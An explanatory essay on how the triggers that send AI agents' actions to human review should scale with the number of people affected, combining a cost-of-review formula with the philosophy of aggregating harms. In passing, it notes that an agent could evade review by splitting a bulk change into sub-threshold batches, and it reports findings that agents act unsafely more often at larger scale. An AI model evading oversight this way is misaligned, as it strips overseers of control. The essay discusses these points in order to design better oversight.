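# How AI oversight triggers should scale with the number of people affected

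## What an oversight trigger is, and how it can depend on numbers

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks step by step, taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, making payments and updating customer records. An oversight trigger is the condition under which such an action goes to a human for review or approval. For example, a bank's agent might be about to lower the daily payment limit for one customer, 1,000 customers or 1,000,000 customers. If the change is a mistake, each customer loses about the same in all three cases, perhaps a late fee after a rent payment bounces. Should a human review the change first in all three cases, in none, or only in the larger ones?

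EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action as impossible once agents run long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, suggests placing those points at high-stakes decisions, irreversible steps such as deleting data or making payments, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal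 and colleagues, lists how to decide which actions need human approval in a given case as an open question.

The stakes of an action depend on the chance of harm, its severity for each person, and the weight given to the number of people affected. Official definitions differ on whether the number of people matters. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a German regulator's guide to the EU's AI Act, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and leaves open whether severity grows with the number of victims. Under the UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a definition for companies that report on human rights, the number of people affected can by itself make an impact severe, as can its gravity or the difficulty of putting things right.

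IMDA names reversibility, access to sensitive data and the number of business processes that an agent supports among the factors that affect impact. Its list, which it calls non-exhaustive, does not include the number of people affected. One of its case studies shows how this omission could matter. Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored each type of IT request on severity, on reversibility and on whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles password resets without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks, and does not handle permission changes at all. None of the three scores directly measures the number of people affected, so a request to reset one password and a request to reset everyone's would be placed in the same tier unless the scorer had counted that number as part of severity.

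### Five shapes

A scaling rule is a function g(N) that gives the weight N affected people add to the stakes. Here g(1) = 1, so one person adds a weight of 1.

A linear rule sets g(N) = N, so doubling the number of people doubles the stakes, and the change to a million accounts weighs a million times as much as the change to one. This assumes that harms to different people can be added up (aggregation), which some philosophers reject when the harms are small. Under a sublinear rule, doubling N less than doubles the stakes. Sublinear rules vary widely. With the square root of N, the million-account change weighs 1,000 times as much as the single-account change, while with 1 + ln N (the natural logarithm) it weighs only about 15 times as much. A flat rule keeps the stakes the same for any N. Under a superlinear rule, doubling N more than doubles the stakes; with N², it quadruples them.

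With a step threshold, nothing changes until N passes a fixed number, and then a duty applies in full. Engineers like such limits because they are easy to write down and audit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an escalation rule of this type: the agent asks a human if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a fixed spending limit. A bank could add a limit on the number of customers affected. The drawback is that the cutoff is arbitrary, since a change to 1,000 accounts may go through while a change to 1,001 waits for approval. And because "or" joins the conditions, each is checked separately, so a large N that is still under its limit doesn't trigger review even if the probability of error is also just under its own.

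### The review rule

To see what the shapes do to a trigger, compare the cost of asking with the cost of not asking. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, h the harm to each person if it is, k the cost of one review in the same units, and c the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action. Without review, the expected loss is p × h × g(N). With review, the bank pays k and still suffers the harm in the cases that the reviewer misses, so its expected loss is k + (1 − c) × p × h × g(N). Review is worth its cost when the second figure is smaller than the first, that is, when

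c × p × h × g(N) > k.

Solving for the probability gives the point at which the agent should ask:

p* = k / (c × h × g(N)).

This reasoning predates AI agents. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, credits Pauker and colleagues with a 1980 model in which a doctor neither tests nor treats below a certain probability of disease. For language models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of this threshold rule for a perfect reviewer (c = 1). An agent that knows its own accuracy minimises expected cost by escalating whenever its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 75%.

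The formula's c is easy to overlook. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers for review by the same product: the estimated chance that an answer is wrong, times the chance that review can fix it, times its impact, divided by the cost of review. In a test on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth, ranking by risk alone caught about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, while ranking by the full product caught about 102. The test used fixed rules in place of human reviewers, so the gap shows the potential gain, not what tired people would achieve.

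Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1, the harm to each wronged customer counts as a loss of 100, and the reviewer catches half of all harmful actions. For a single customer, p* = 1 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.02, so the agent should ask for a review if the chance of a mistake is above one in 50. For larger N, the threshold depends on how total harm grows with the number of customers affected.

| Scaling rule | N = 1 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
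|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, g = 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic, g = 1 + ln N | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.0013 |
| Square root, g = √N | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Linear, g = N | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.00000002 |
| Superlinear, g = N² | 0.02 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000000002 | 0.00000000000002 |
| Step threshold at 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | always review | always review |

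Suppose the agent puts the chance of a mistake at one in 1,000 and the change covers 10,000 accounts. The linear and square-root rules require a human to see the change first, but the logarithmic and flat rules don't. The choice of shape shouldn't be left until after the other parameters are settled, because at this size the linear and flat results differ by a factor of 10,000, far more than any plausible disagreement about k or c.

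The linear column is hard to apply, though, because at N = 10,000 an agent would have to tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of three in a million. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how well eight models judged their own accuracy on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%, but on particular groups of cases its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low or 27 too high. Newer models may well do better, but they would have to improve by several orders of magnitude, because a bias of even one percentage point is far larger than a threshold of two in a million. For large N, then, a linear rule amounts in practice to "always ask", and a company that adopts one might as well write it as a step threshold.

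The same experiments suggest that the company could not skip the formula and rely on the model's judgment. When the researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was, GPT-5-mini became more likely to escalate than to act only below about 53% accuracy, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so below about 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. Agents also don't reliably become more careful when more people are affected. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) altered one feature at a time in 157 recorded agent runs, treating scale ("one recipient vs. all employees") as separate from the intensity of the harm. In scenarios where carrying out the request could not be safe, the models acted unsafely 57% of the time after a change in scale and 38% of the time after a change in harm intensity. Much of that gap may come from the underlying scenarios, since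 only 14 of the 78 cases in which a model had behaved safely before the change in scale turned unsafe after it. Still, an agent that weighed numbers properly should rarely become less careful because more people could be harmed.

### How much numbers matter, and when to ask

People arguing about triggers often confuse two questions. The moral question is how much worse it is to harm N people than to harm one, and its answer determines only g(N). The design question is at what probability the agent should stop and ask, given that answer. This probability also depends on k, c and h, each of which can vary with N for reasons unrelated to ethics.

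Review cost is the clearest example. If the bank's reviewer can check the change by reading one line of code, k stays at 1 however many accounts the line affects. If the reviewer has to open every account, k grows in proportion to N, the two Ns cancel, and p* is 0.02 at every size, even for someone who holds that a million harms are exactly a million times as bad as one. So a trigger that stays constant as N grows doesn't show that whoever set it thinks the number of people harmed is morally irrelevant. Besides wages, k includes what *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes as attention taken from other work. For example, a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for a fragile one.

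Reversibility lowers h, the harm per customer. If the bank can restore the old limits within minutes, h might fall from 100 to 1. For one customer, p* is then 2, which is higher than any probability can be, so review is never worthwhile and a later audit is enough. For 10,000 customers under a linear rule, p* is 0.0002, so review may be worthwhile even though the change is easy to undo.

EDPS collects evidence that people miss errors when a machine presents them confidently. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong. In the review rule, a fall in c from 0.5 to 0.1 raises p* fivefold. This means fewer reviews, because a review that catches almost nothing is mostly wasted effort. It is better to raise c, which requires measuring it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends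 inserting known-bad outputs into the approval stream and recording how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends a maximum load per reviewer, since c can fall as requests pile up (approval fatigue).

The basic rule also assumes that a review can stop a harmful action but never cause one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a junior agent can hand a task to a senior one that gets it right with probability q, at a cost γ (gamma), and an error causes a loss of L. Ignoring the cost of the junior's remaining steps, handing over is worthwhile when the junior's chance of error exceeds (1 − q) + γ/L. If q is 0.95 and γ is 1, the threshold is 6% when L = 100 and just above 5% when L = 1,000,000. It never falls below 5%, the senior agent's own error rate, so an agent that errs less often than its reviewer should keep the decision however steeply the stakes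 rise with N. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a similar calculation in medicine, where a test is imperfect and the harm of treating healthy people after a false alarm counts against testing. The basic rule roughly fits a reviewer who can only block a change, if blocking it does little harm. The second model fits better when the reviewer makes the decision afresh, and in that case a larger number of people affected is a reason to ask a human only if the human is more reliable than the AI.

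Conversely, someone who gives numbers no moral weight may still want a trigger that depends on them, because p can rise with N. If each account independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious error, the chance that at least one customer suffers such an error is 0.01% for a single account and about 63% for 10,000 accounts.

### One large decision or many small ones

An agent can affect 10,000 people by making one change to 10,000 accounts or by making 10,000 changes that each affect one account. The review rule treats these two cases very differently. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies the second case in content moderation, where a system handles items one by one and decides whether to escalate each by weighing the cost of a missed error against the reviewer's time at an hourly rate. Each decision has N = 1, so with the bank's numbers p* is 0.02 for every decision, however many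 there are.

If every change has a 0.01 chance of a mistake, the expected loss without review is 10,000 in both situations. Reviewing the single bulk change costs 1 and saves 5,000. Reviewing the small changes separately also saves 5,000 but costs 10,000. Under a linear rule, then, bulk actions have a low threshold because one review protects everybody at once, even without any extra aversion to large disasters.

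An agent can escape oversight if it splits a bulk change into small batches. Under any rule where stakes rise with N, each batch has a higher p* than the whole change would. If the rule uses a step threshold of 5,000, batches of 4,000 never trigger it. The trigger therefore has to count all the actions that come from one instruction together.

When many small decisions share a rule, a human can review the rule. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already ratify rules rather than individual actions. It proposes a "delegation envelope" inside which an agent acts alone, with more confidence required as severity rises. Approving the envelope is one large decision, and N should include everyone the rule will govern. This is the right way to count when errors would be correlated, with the same fault repeated in case after case.

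When decisions stay separate, a company can review a share of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how large that share should be. If errors stay where they occur, the company should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In the book's example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the agent's operator should check about a fifth of them.

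Often, however, the number of reviewers is fixed, and the trigger determines a case's place in a queue. Suppose one reviewer has time for one more case today, and the bank's agent has two changes waiting. One affects 10,000 accounts and has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. The other affects a single account and has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Both have the same h and c. Under a linear rule, the bulk change scores 1 and the single-account change scores 0.2, so the bulk change goes to the reviewer. Under a square-root rule, the bulk change scores only 0.01, so the single-account change goes first.

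## One man's shocks against millions of viewers: whether many harms add up

Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s over the kind of choice a reviewer faces when there is time for only one of two cases. The best-known example comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The station can either free him now by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching, or leave him in pain until the match ends. Scanlon argues that the station should help Jones now, however large the audience.

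An article in Politika, a French online encyclopedia, compares this case with one in which the owner of a small yacht can reach only one of two islands before the tide covers them. One person is on the first island and two are on the second. Most people's first thought is that the owner should save the two, so numbers seem to matter here, although they don't seem to matter in the transmitter room. Philosophers who never add harms together have trouble explaining why the owner should save the two, while those who always add them have trouble explaining why the millions of viewers don't outweigh Jones. Those who add harms only in some cases have to explain which cases.

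### Taurek's case against adding

The classic attack on adding is by Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*. His main example, as Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, describes it, concerns a life-saving drug. David needs the whole supply to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek denies that whoever holds the drug must give it to the five just because there are more of them. The argument goes roughly like this:

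1. A death or a pain matters because of what it costs the person who undergoes it.
2. Nobody undergoes the total. If many people each have a minor headache, their discomfort "does not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine".
3. The right comparison is therefore between one person's loss and another person's loss, never between one person's loss and a sum.
4. David stands to lose his life and so does each of the five, so every comparison is a tie.

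Philosophers now call this method pairwise comparison, as *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) explains. In the transmitter case, it compares Jones with each viewer separately. His shocks are far worse than missing part of a match, so the method favors helping him however many people are watching.

One response to the tie in the drug case is to toss a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the reasoning with a similar case, in which there are swimmers on two rocks. A coin toss gives everyone an even chance of rescue, and any other rule gives someone a lower chance. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, points out that readers often wrongly believe Taurek requires a lottery, when he thinks a rescuer may save the smaller group simply out of preference.

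Taurek also has an argument that doesn't involve numbers, which Parfit (1978) reconstructs in *Innumerate ethics* with two strangers, X and Y. Suppose someone can save either X's life or Y's arm. If the choice were Y's, Y would be allowed to save his own arm. What an outsider ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. Therefore it can't be true that the outsider ought to save X's life. Parfit questions the second premise, since Y might be allowed to favour himself in a way that an outsider isn't. On numbers, Parfit replies that a rescuer who saves the larger group does give each person equal weight, because each counts for one and so more people count for more.

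*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. For example, a rescuer can save Ann, save Bob, or save both Bob and Cal with no extra effort. If numbers don't count, saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Bob, and also exactly as good as saving Bob and Cal. Those can't both be true, because saving Bob and leaving Cal to drown for no reason is plainly worse than saving them both. A defender of Taurek can reply that he only says what a rescuer may do and never ranks outcomes as better or worse overall. That reply is consistent, but it is little use to a company that wants to rank cases by importance.

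### The chain argument for adding everything

Full aggregationists think that harms to different people always add up, so enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Their main argument is a chain:

1. For any harm, there is a slightly milder harm that is worse overall if enough more people suffer it.
2. A finite number of such steps leads from a terrible harm to a trivial one.
3. "Worse than" is transitive: if the first thing is worse than the second, and the second is worse than the third, then the first is worse than the third.
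4. Therefore some number of trivial harms is worse than one terrible harm.

Each step is hard to reject on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. Few would make the million suffer to spare one person a single extra day. Alastair Norcross, whose article *Comparing Harms* compares headaches with a human life, accepts the conclusion these steps lead to. So does John Halstead in his 2016 article *The Numbers Always Count*.

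Suppose that eight steps lead from Jones's shocks to a viewer's disappointment, and that ten people at each step outweigh one person at the step before. Then 100 million disappointed viewers outweigh Jones, just as ten people with slightly milder shocks seem to, and the station should leave him where he is. Most people find this very hard to accept. A full aggregationist can answer that nobody has a reliable sense of how much 100 million of anything is, and some experiments support this.

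The conclusion is also only about whether harms add up, and it doesn't settle which acts are forbidden. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, notes that a person can think we should save a vast crowd from headaches rather than one person from death, and still think it wrong to kill somebody to prevent those headaches.

The chain shows only that some number of small harms is enough to outweigh one large harm. A linear rule also needs the premise that each additional person counts for as much as the first, which Parfit's reply to Taurek supplies.

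### Adding only when the harms are close enough

Tomlin illustrates the middle position with two choices. In each, a rescuer can save either one person from death or a larger number of people from a lesser harm, which is paralysis in the first choice and a mild headache in the second. Many people would prevent the paralysis if the group were large enough, but would never let the one person die to prevent headaches, however many there were. Philosophers call the view that accepts both judgements "limited aggregation". Frances Kamm defended a version of it in the 1990s, and Scanlon's 1998 book has a similar idea, that a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger.

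Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim here is a person's moral demand for help. As Tomlin sets it out, the rule has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy all of them.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's well-being, and the worse off the person would be without it.
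4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Suppose a claim against death has a strength of 1,000, a claim against severe impairment 110, and a claim against mild impairment 12. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. One dying person's claim then outweighs the claims of nine people facing severe impairment, which total 990, but not those of ten, which total 1,100. The dying person's claim also outweighs those of a million people facing mild impairment. Those claims would total 12 million, but each is about 1% as strong as the claim against death, so they are not relevant and are not added up.

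The one-tenth cutoff is invented, and Voorhoeve doesn't offer a number. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), he instead proposes counting a person's claim only if you could sympathize with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Steuwer uses a closely related test in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*. A person may plausibly save herself from paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result, so paraplegia is relevant to death. But she may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a headache is irrelevant. Taurek gave Y the same kind of permission, to save his own arm rather than X's life. Taurek concluded from it that an outsider has no duty to save X's life, whereas here it only determines whose claims are added up.

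### Breaking ties without a sum

Limited aggregationists who object to adding up harms still think the yacht owner should save two islanders, B and C, rather than one, A. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, makes this surprisingly hard to justify. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, and that people may reject a principle only because of what it would mean for them personally. A, B and C each stand to lose the same thing, so none of them seems to have a stronger objection than the others.

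In his 1998 book, Scanlon argued that C breaks the tie. If the owner may still treat the choice as a tie once C arrives, C can complain that her life has made no difference. Kamm made a similar argument, in which A and B balance each other and no one is left to balance C. Henning thinks that an objection by Michael Otsuka defeats it. If we compare people one pair at a time, A ties with B, and then A ties with C. C can break the tie only if B is still counted against A, which means that B and C are being counted together. Steuwer mentions another problem Otsuka raised, which is that a lottery weighted two to one would let C's presence make a difference without guaranteeing that she is saved.

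In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) accepts Otsuka's objection and says it was a mistake to compare only one person's reasons with one other person's. His new argument starts with A, who is considering whether to reject the principle "save the larger group". A's one reason to reject it is that A will die. B's life and C's life are both reasons not to reject it, and A has to consider both. Reasons often add up when one person is deciding something. For example, a father might go home early because his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice, even if neither reason would be enough alone. B's reason balances A's, and C's reason remains, so A can't reasonably reject the principle.

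A follower of Taurek could object that the argument still adds up the harms and only has A do the adding. But I think the more important limit, which Scanlon states himself, is that the argument works only when everyone stands to lose the same thing.

 He knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

Scanlon also returns to Jones, and now thinks that relevance depends on more than how serious the harms are. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it. These expectations give the company obligations, but a man's great pain cancels them, so the viewers have no claims left to add up. When the company schedules routine maintenance, its obligations to viewers still hold, and it should choose a time when few people are watching. Scanlon admits that this account makes relevance partly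 a moral judgment, which weakens his theory's power to explain morality without relying on moral judgments.

### Objections to limited aggregation

*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) describes three islands that need a ship's supply of medicine. Without it, the one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 people on island C will each lose a finger. Suppose that losing an arm is close enough in seriousness to dying, and losing a finger is close enough to losing an arm, but losing a finger is not close enough to dying. If the captain can reach only one of any two islands, limited aggregation favours B over A, C over B, and A over C, so these choices form a cycle.

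Limited aggregationists escape the chain argument by accepting each step but denying that the steps combine. Critics see the resulting circle of choices as irrational. Tomlin replies that "ought to be chosen over" need not be transitive, and that even a utilitarian can end up in a circle. For example, if one candidate for a prize would be miserable about losing to a particular rival, who should get the prize can depend on who else is in the running. Voorhoeve similarly treats "save C when A is the alternative" and "save C when B is the alternative" as different options. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that this defence fails.

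A related objection concerns irrelevant alternatives. If the captain can reach any one of the three islands, the natural extension of Voorhoeve's rule doesn't count the fingers, because they now compete with a death, and the captain should go to B. If island A is out of reach, the captain should go to C, even though the ship wasn't going to A anyway. Steuwer replies that the available options affect what a rescuer can say to the people left behind. With A in reach, a captain who sails to C has let someone die to save fingers. This is a reasonable defence of a single decision, but it is awkward for a review queue, because the order of two cases could change when a third arrives.

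Tomlin's own objection is about groups whose members face different harms. With the strengths used earlier, ten people facing severe impairment outweigh one dying person by 1,100 to 1,000. Now add ten people facing mild impairment to each side. The ten on the dying person's side add 120, because their claims are relevant when weighed against severe impairment. The ten on the other side add nothing, because their claims are not relevant when weighed against a death. The dying person's group now outweighs the other by 1,120 to 1,100, even though the same claims were added to both sides.

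The obvious repair is to compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side, but then adding a person in mortal danger to a group can make the group less worth saving. A group of 111 people facing mild impairment beats 11 people facing severe impairment, with a total of 1,332 against 1,210. If a dying person joins the 111, the mild claims become irrelevant, the group's total falls to 1,000, and it loses.

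Steuwer tries to avoid both results by balancing claims one after another, starting with the strongest, and letting the unbalanced claims decide. He also gives a person with a strong claim a veto over any type of claim that is trivial by comparison, if counting it would make her lose. A type of claim then counts on both sides or on neither. When the dying person joins the 111 people, their claims still count, because they help her and she has no reason to exclude them.

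Joe Horton has a harder case for limited aggregation. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates it with hospital wards:

| Ward | Patients |
|---|---|
| A | 1 facing death |
| B | 5 facing the loss of a limb |
| C | 100 facing paraplegia |
| D | 1,000 facing the loss of a finger |

Hart assumes that four lost limbs match one death, so B outweighs A. The 1,000 fingers in D also outweigh the paraplegia in C, which suggests that B and D together should outweigh A and C together. But A outweighs D, because fingers are irrelevant to a death, and C easily outweighs B, which suggests the opposite. No version of limited aggregation can satisfy both pairings, so every version has to allow that two options can each win separately but lose when combined.

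Hart accepts this and argues that it is tolerable. He compares claims to football players, who affect one another, so a team can have the better player in every position and still lose. His own rule matches each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. It matches the lost limbs with the paraplegia, which leaves nothing to match the death, so A and C win. Hart thinks a rule fails if it lets a winning ward lose because it has gained more patients, with more serious conditions, than its rival. His rule avoids that result, but he says Steuwer's does not.

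Horton also asks why the right choice should depend on whether a rescuer can press two buttons at once or has to press them one after the other. Hart replies that, regardless of timing, two choices form a single decision if what the rescuer does in one limits the options in the other. By that test, two batches of an AI agent's work that compete for the same reviewer belong to one decision, even if the agent submits them an hour apart.

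Some philosophers would give up part of the original intuition. Steuwer names Korbinian Rüger among those who doubt that trivial harms must never break a tie between two lives. Rüger would instead add up all harms when ranking outcomes, but let a very strong individual claim sometimes rule out choosing the best outcome.

In Kowalczyk's new puzzle, fog keeps the captain from knowing which of the three islands the ship is beside. The ship is equally likely to be beside A with B in reach, beside B with C in reach, or beside C with A in reach. Going to the farther island means a stressful delay for the people saved there. Limited aggregation favours the farther island wherever the ship is, so it seems that the captain should go there. But every islander has the same one-in-three chance of rescue whether the captain chooses the nearer or the farther island, and choosing the nearer one avoids the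 delay, so all 1,001,001 people would prefer it.

A limited aggregationist therefore has to choose whether to judge by the harms people would end up suffering (ex post) or by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante). Kowalczyk states a version of the view for each and leaves the choice open. The choice matters more when a small risk falls on millions of people.

These objections are serious for anyone who wants a complete moral theory. Most of them apply only when there are three or more options, groups with mixed harms, or uncertainty about who is in which position. They matter less in the simplest case, where an agent makes one change that would harm everyone about equally.

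### Counting votes

Henning tries to explain why numbers matter without adding up harms. Henning argues that people whose lives are at stake have a claim to a say in the decision as well as a claim to be saved. Rescuers should therefore give each person as much influence as impartiality allows, and majority rule does this. If everyone votes for their own rescue, the larger group wins.

Henning argues that people can share influence equally even though they can't share a place in the lifeboat, so the rescuer never has to say that two people's claims outweigh one person's. It also follows that the larger group has no special priority if people would vote otherwise. Many countries put patients who need several organs on transplant waiting lists, although the same organs could save several other people. Henning sees nothing wrong with this if the people affected had a democratic role in setting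 the rule. He also argues that his approach explains why numbers matter only when the harms are fairly close in size.

The approach has two limitations for an oversight trigger. First, Henning restricts it to duties to help and says that it doesn't extend to harming some people in order to help more, whereas a bank's agent that wrongly lowers payment limits is doing harm. Second, a vote doesn't measure the stakes, because an option wins whether its majority is one or a million, so the result can't be put into the formula for p*. A bank could still use Henning's idea by asking its customers which changes should need human approval.

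### From moral views to scaling rules

The other three views do lead to scaling rules, although they concern rescues rather than AI. The most important step in applying them is to identify correctly what competes with the customers' claims. In the basic review rule, only the cost of a review does. In the earlier example, a review costs 1 and a mistaken change costs each customer 100.

A full aggregationist counts the harm to N customers as 100 × N, which is the linear rule. Someone who uses pairwise comparison counts it as 100 for any N, because no customer loses more than 100. This is the flat rule, with h set by the worst harm to any one person. The flat rule is a little stricter than Taurek's view, since he doubts that we must always prevent even the larger of two individual harms.

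Limited aggregation applies a severity test before counting people. Here every customer's loss passes, because a late fee is a bigger loss than the few minutes a review takes, so the harm is again 100 × N. A limited aggregationist and a full aggregationist would therefore set the same trigger. The transmitter case thus gives the bank no reason to ignore small harms when the alternative is a short review.

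They disagree once reviews are scarce. Suppose a reviewer has time for one more case and must choose between the bulk change and a decision to freeze one customer's account, which could make the customer lose her home. Suppose also that this loss counts as 1,000,000, that the one-tenth cutoff still applies, and that the two cases are equally likely to be mistaken and equally easy to correct.

| View | Late fees for N customers, against the cost of a review | Late fees for N customers, against one lost home | Scaling rule |
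|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 100 × N | 100 × N, so the bulk change goes first above 10,000 customers | Linear |
| Pairwise comparison | 100 | 100, so the frozen account always goes first | Flat, set by the worst individual harm |
| Limited aggregation | 100 × N | 0, so the frozen account always goes first | Severity test, then linear |

A bank that found limited aggregation convincing could use a linear trigger to decide which actions need review, and a severity test to decide which reviews come first when there isn't time for all of them. It would have to choose its own cutoff, and either accept that a new case can reorder the queue or sort cases into fixed severity bands and count people only within each band. Fixed bands keep the order stable, but harms that are almost equally bad can fall into different bands.

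### What could justify a smooth curve

None of these positions straightforwardly produces a smooth sublinear rule such as the square root of N. Pairwise comparison gives no weight to additional people, and the other two views give every additional person full weight once they count a harm at all. Under a square-root rule, the millionth customer adds about one two-thousandth as much weight as the first, although both lose the same amount.

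Steuwer criticises a related proposal, under which the total value of preventing a harm approaches an upper limit as more people are involved. He points out that once enough people are safe from a severe disability, curing one headache would be better than saving one more person from that disability. The square root has no upper limit, but it has the same problem because the value of helping one more person still shrinks towards zero.

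A sublinear rule also makes the total depend on how someone groups the cases. Under the square-root rule, one change to a million accounts weighs 1,000. If a thousand separate changes affect 1,000 accounts each, every change weighs about 32 and the total is roughly 32,000, even though the same customers lose the same money.

Uncertainty about which moral view is right doesn't help much either. Someone who gives equal credence to the flat and linear rules and takes the ordinary average gets (1 + N)/2, which is about 500,000 for a million people and still grows linearly with N. The geometric average of 1 and N is the square root of N, but using it needs a separate defence, and being halfway between two camps is more a political reason than a moral one. Making relevance a matter of degree, so that smaller harms gradually count for less, would smooth the severity test but leave the counting linear.

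The most promising justification is factual. A company usually knows how many accounts a change touches, but not how many customers it will hurt. If the bank lowers the limit first for customers who make large payments, extending the change to everyone else mostly adds people who never come near the limit. Total harm then grows more slowly than the number of accounts, even if harm to the millionth person counts as much as harm to the first. The bank could estimate how much more slowly from its payment records.

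## A small risk or a tiny harm spread over millions of people

A company that changes a million accounts rarely knows in advance whom it will hurt, so each customer faces a risk of harm. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, uses a car to show how a risk can look different to one person than to a whole country. In the example, a technical fault gives each car a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a death. A buyer might well accept that, since the average death rate in Dutch traffic is about four times as high. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the fault causes 0.01 deaths a year on average, or one death a century. If it sells 10 million, the fault causes about 100 deaths a year. The public may find that unacceptable, even though each owner is in no more danger than if the maker had sold only 1,000.

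A linear rule is based on the total number of deaths. The arguments against adding up harms seem to support considering each owner's risk instead, but Taurek and Scanlon built them on cases where everyone knows who will suffer. Philosophers disagree about how to extend these arguments to risk.

### Judging by each person's prospects

On the ex ante view, a person's claim against a risk is as strong as their claim against the harm itself, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends this view for contractualists. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

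- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a separate 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine does nothing.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already name because of a genetic trait.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, even though Vaccines 2 and 3 would both leave about 1,000 children dead. To explain why, Frick considers one child, Ann, for whom full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. Whoever chooses Vaccine 2 can therefore tell every family afterwards that the choice was in their own child's interest, which nobody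 could tell the families of the 1,000 named children who would die under Vaccine 3.

The number of people affected makes no difference to this comparison. Each child's claim against Vaccine 2 is a thousandth as strong as a claim against certain death, whether ten children get the vaccine or ten million. Likewise, a car owner has no stronger claim against the fault because ten million other people bought the same car. An oversight trigger based on this view would not vary with the number of people affected, and harm would be measured by the largest expected loss to any one person.

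The vaccine case suits the view unusually well, because the children who bear the risk also get the benefit. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones will die unless the mine's owners pay for a costly rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since no worker's claim to a two-point reduction in risk is as strong as Jones's claim to be saved from certain death. With 1,000 workers, the safety improvements would save 20 lives on average, and Frick accepts that the owners should let Jones die if the number of workers is large enough. Frick explains this by adding a separate moral reason to improve people's well-being overall, but doesn't say how many workers it would take. Rüger objects that a theory predicts very little if other principles can be added whenever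 it gives the wrong answer.

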